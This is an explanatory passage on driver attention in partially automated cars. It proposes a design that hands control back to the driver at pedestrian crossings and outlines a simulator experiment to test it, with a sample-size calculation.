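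Shorter periods of supervision deserve more research. Because the vigilance decrement appears early in laboratory tasks, a rest every two hours would come too late to prevent it. A car could instead return control to the driver for a few minutes in every 15, although the handovers would add risks. Training has weaker support, because it made little difference to how many Volvo drivers crashed. Companies can also select test operators and seat a second person beside them, which manufacturers cannot do with car owners.

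### A design for one crossing

The evidence favours having drivers drive at a crossing rather than only watch. A partially automated car approaching a zebra crossing on the shopping street at 50 km/h could hand control to the driver every time, whether or not it has detected anybody. The driver would then have no second instruction to wait for.

| Distance to crossing | What the car does | What the driver does |
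|---:|---|---|
| 167 m | Sounds a chime, announces "Crossing ahead, you drive" and starts slowing to 30 km/h | Looks up, takes the wheel and puts a foot over the brake |
| 126 m | Reaches 30 km/h and releases control once the driver steers and uses a pedal | Takes over and checks both pavements |
| 40 m | Brakes gently to a stop if the driver has not taken over | Drives, ready to stop |
| 0 m | Keeps emergency braking on | Drives over the crossing once it is clear |
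| 20 m past | Offers automation again if the next crossing is over 500 m away | Chooses whether to switch it on |

The first warning comes at the same distance as in the Munich experiment, where every driver who was not already watching looked up within four seconds. Because the car slows, the driver has about 14 seconds to take over. If the driver does nothing, the car stops about 23 metres before the crossing.

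The lower speed lets the driver react later and still stop in time. The driver on the shopping street who waited a second for the car to brake needed 49 metres to stop. At 30 km/h, she would have needed 26 metres and could have avoided the collision. On a street with frequent crossings, the automation would stay off and the driver would drive the whole way.

This design has weaknesses. A driver might think the car was still steering, so the car must not release control until it has detected both steering and a foot on a pedal. Drivers might find the handovers annoying and let the car stop by itself, which would frustrate the people behind and could cause rear-end collisions. For people who cross the road away from a crossing, the design adds no protection beyond what emergency braking and an attentive driver can provide.

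Nobody has tested this exact design, so it would need a surprise-event test. Researchers could recruit people who already use partial automation and randomly assign them to three groups. One group would use the new design, another would supervise the car through every crossing, and a third would drive manually throughout. Each person would complete several simulator drives over two weeks, so that the handovers became routine. All three groups would approach crossings at 30 km/h, so that a difference in speed could not explain the results.

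Late in the final drive, a pedestrian would step out from behind a parked van when the car was 22 metres away. The automation would not detect the pedestrian, and the researchers would have switched off the emergency braking. A driver who reacted within 1.5 seconds would need about 18 metres to stop, while one who took a second longer would need 26 and would hit the pedestrian. The main result would be the share of drivers in each group who hit the pedestrian. The researchers would also record where drivers were looking and when they began to brake.

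Each person can provide only one result, so the groups must be fairly large. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the expected collision rates in two groups and *p̄* is their average, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

*n* = [1.96√(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

If 28% of supervising drivers hit the pedestrian, as in the Volvo experiments, and a new design reduced this to 10%, a study would need about 74 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 0.05 threshold. Showing that the design is as safe as manual driving could take many more.

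Collision rates alone would not explain why drivers failed, so for additional participants in each group, the simulator screen would go blank one second after the pedestrian appeared. The researchers would then ask whether anyone was near the crossing, where the person was and what the participant expected the car to do. Some of these participants would see the same scene without a pedestrian, so the researchers could count false reports of one.

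If supervising drivers could say where the pedestrian was but expected the car to brake, the main problem would be an expectation mismatch, and giving them control should help. If they were looking at the pedestrian but could not report one, inattentional blindness would be more likely. Giving them control might then help less, because people driving manually can also look without noticing.
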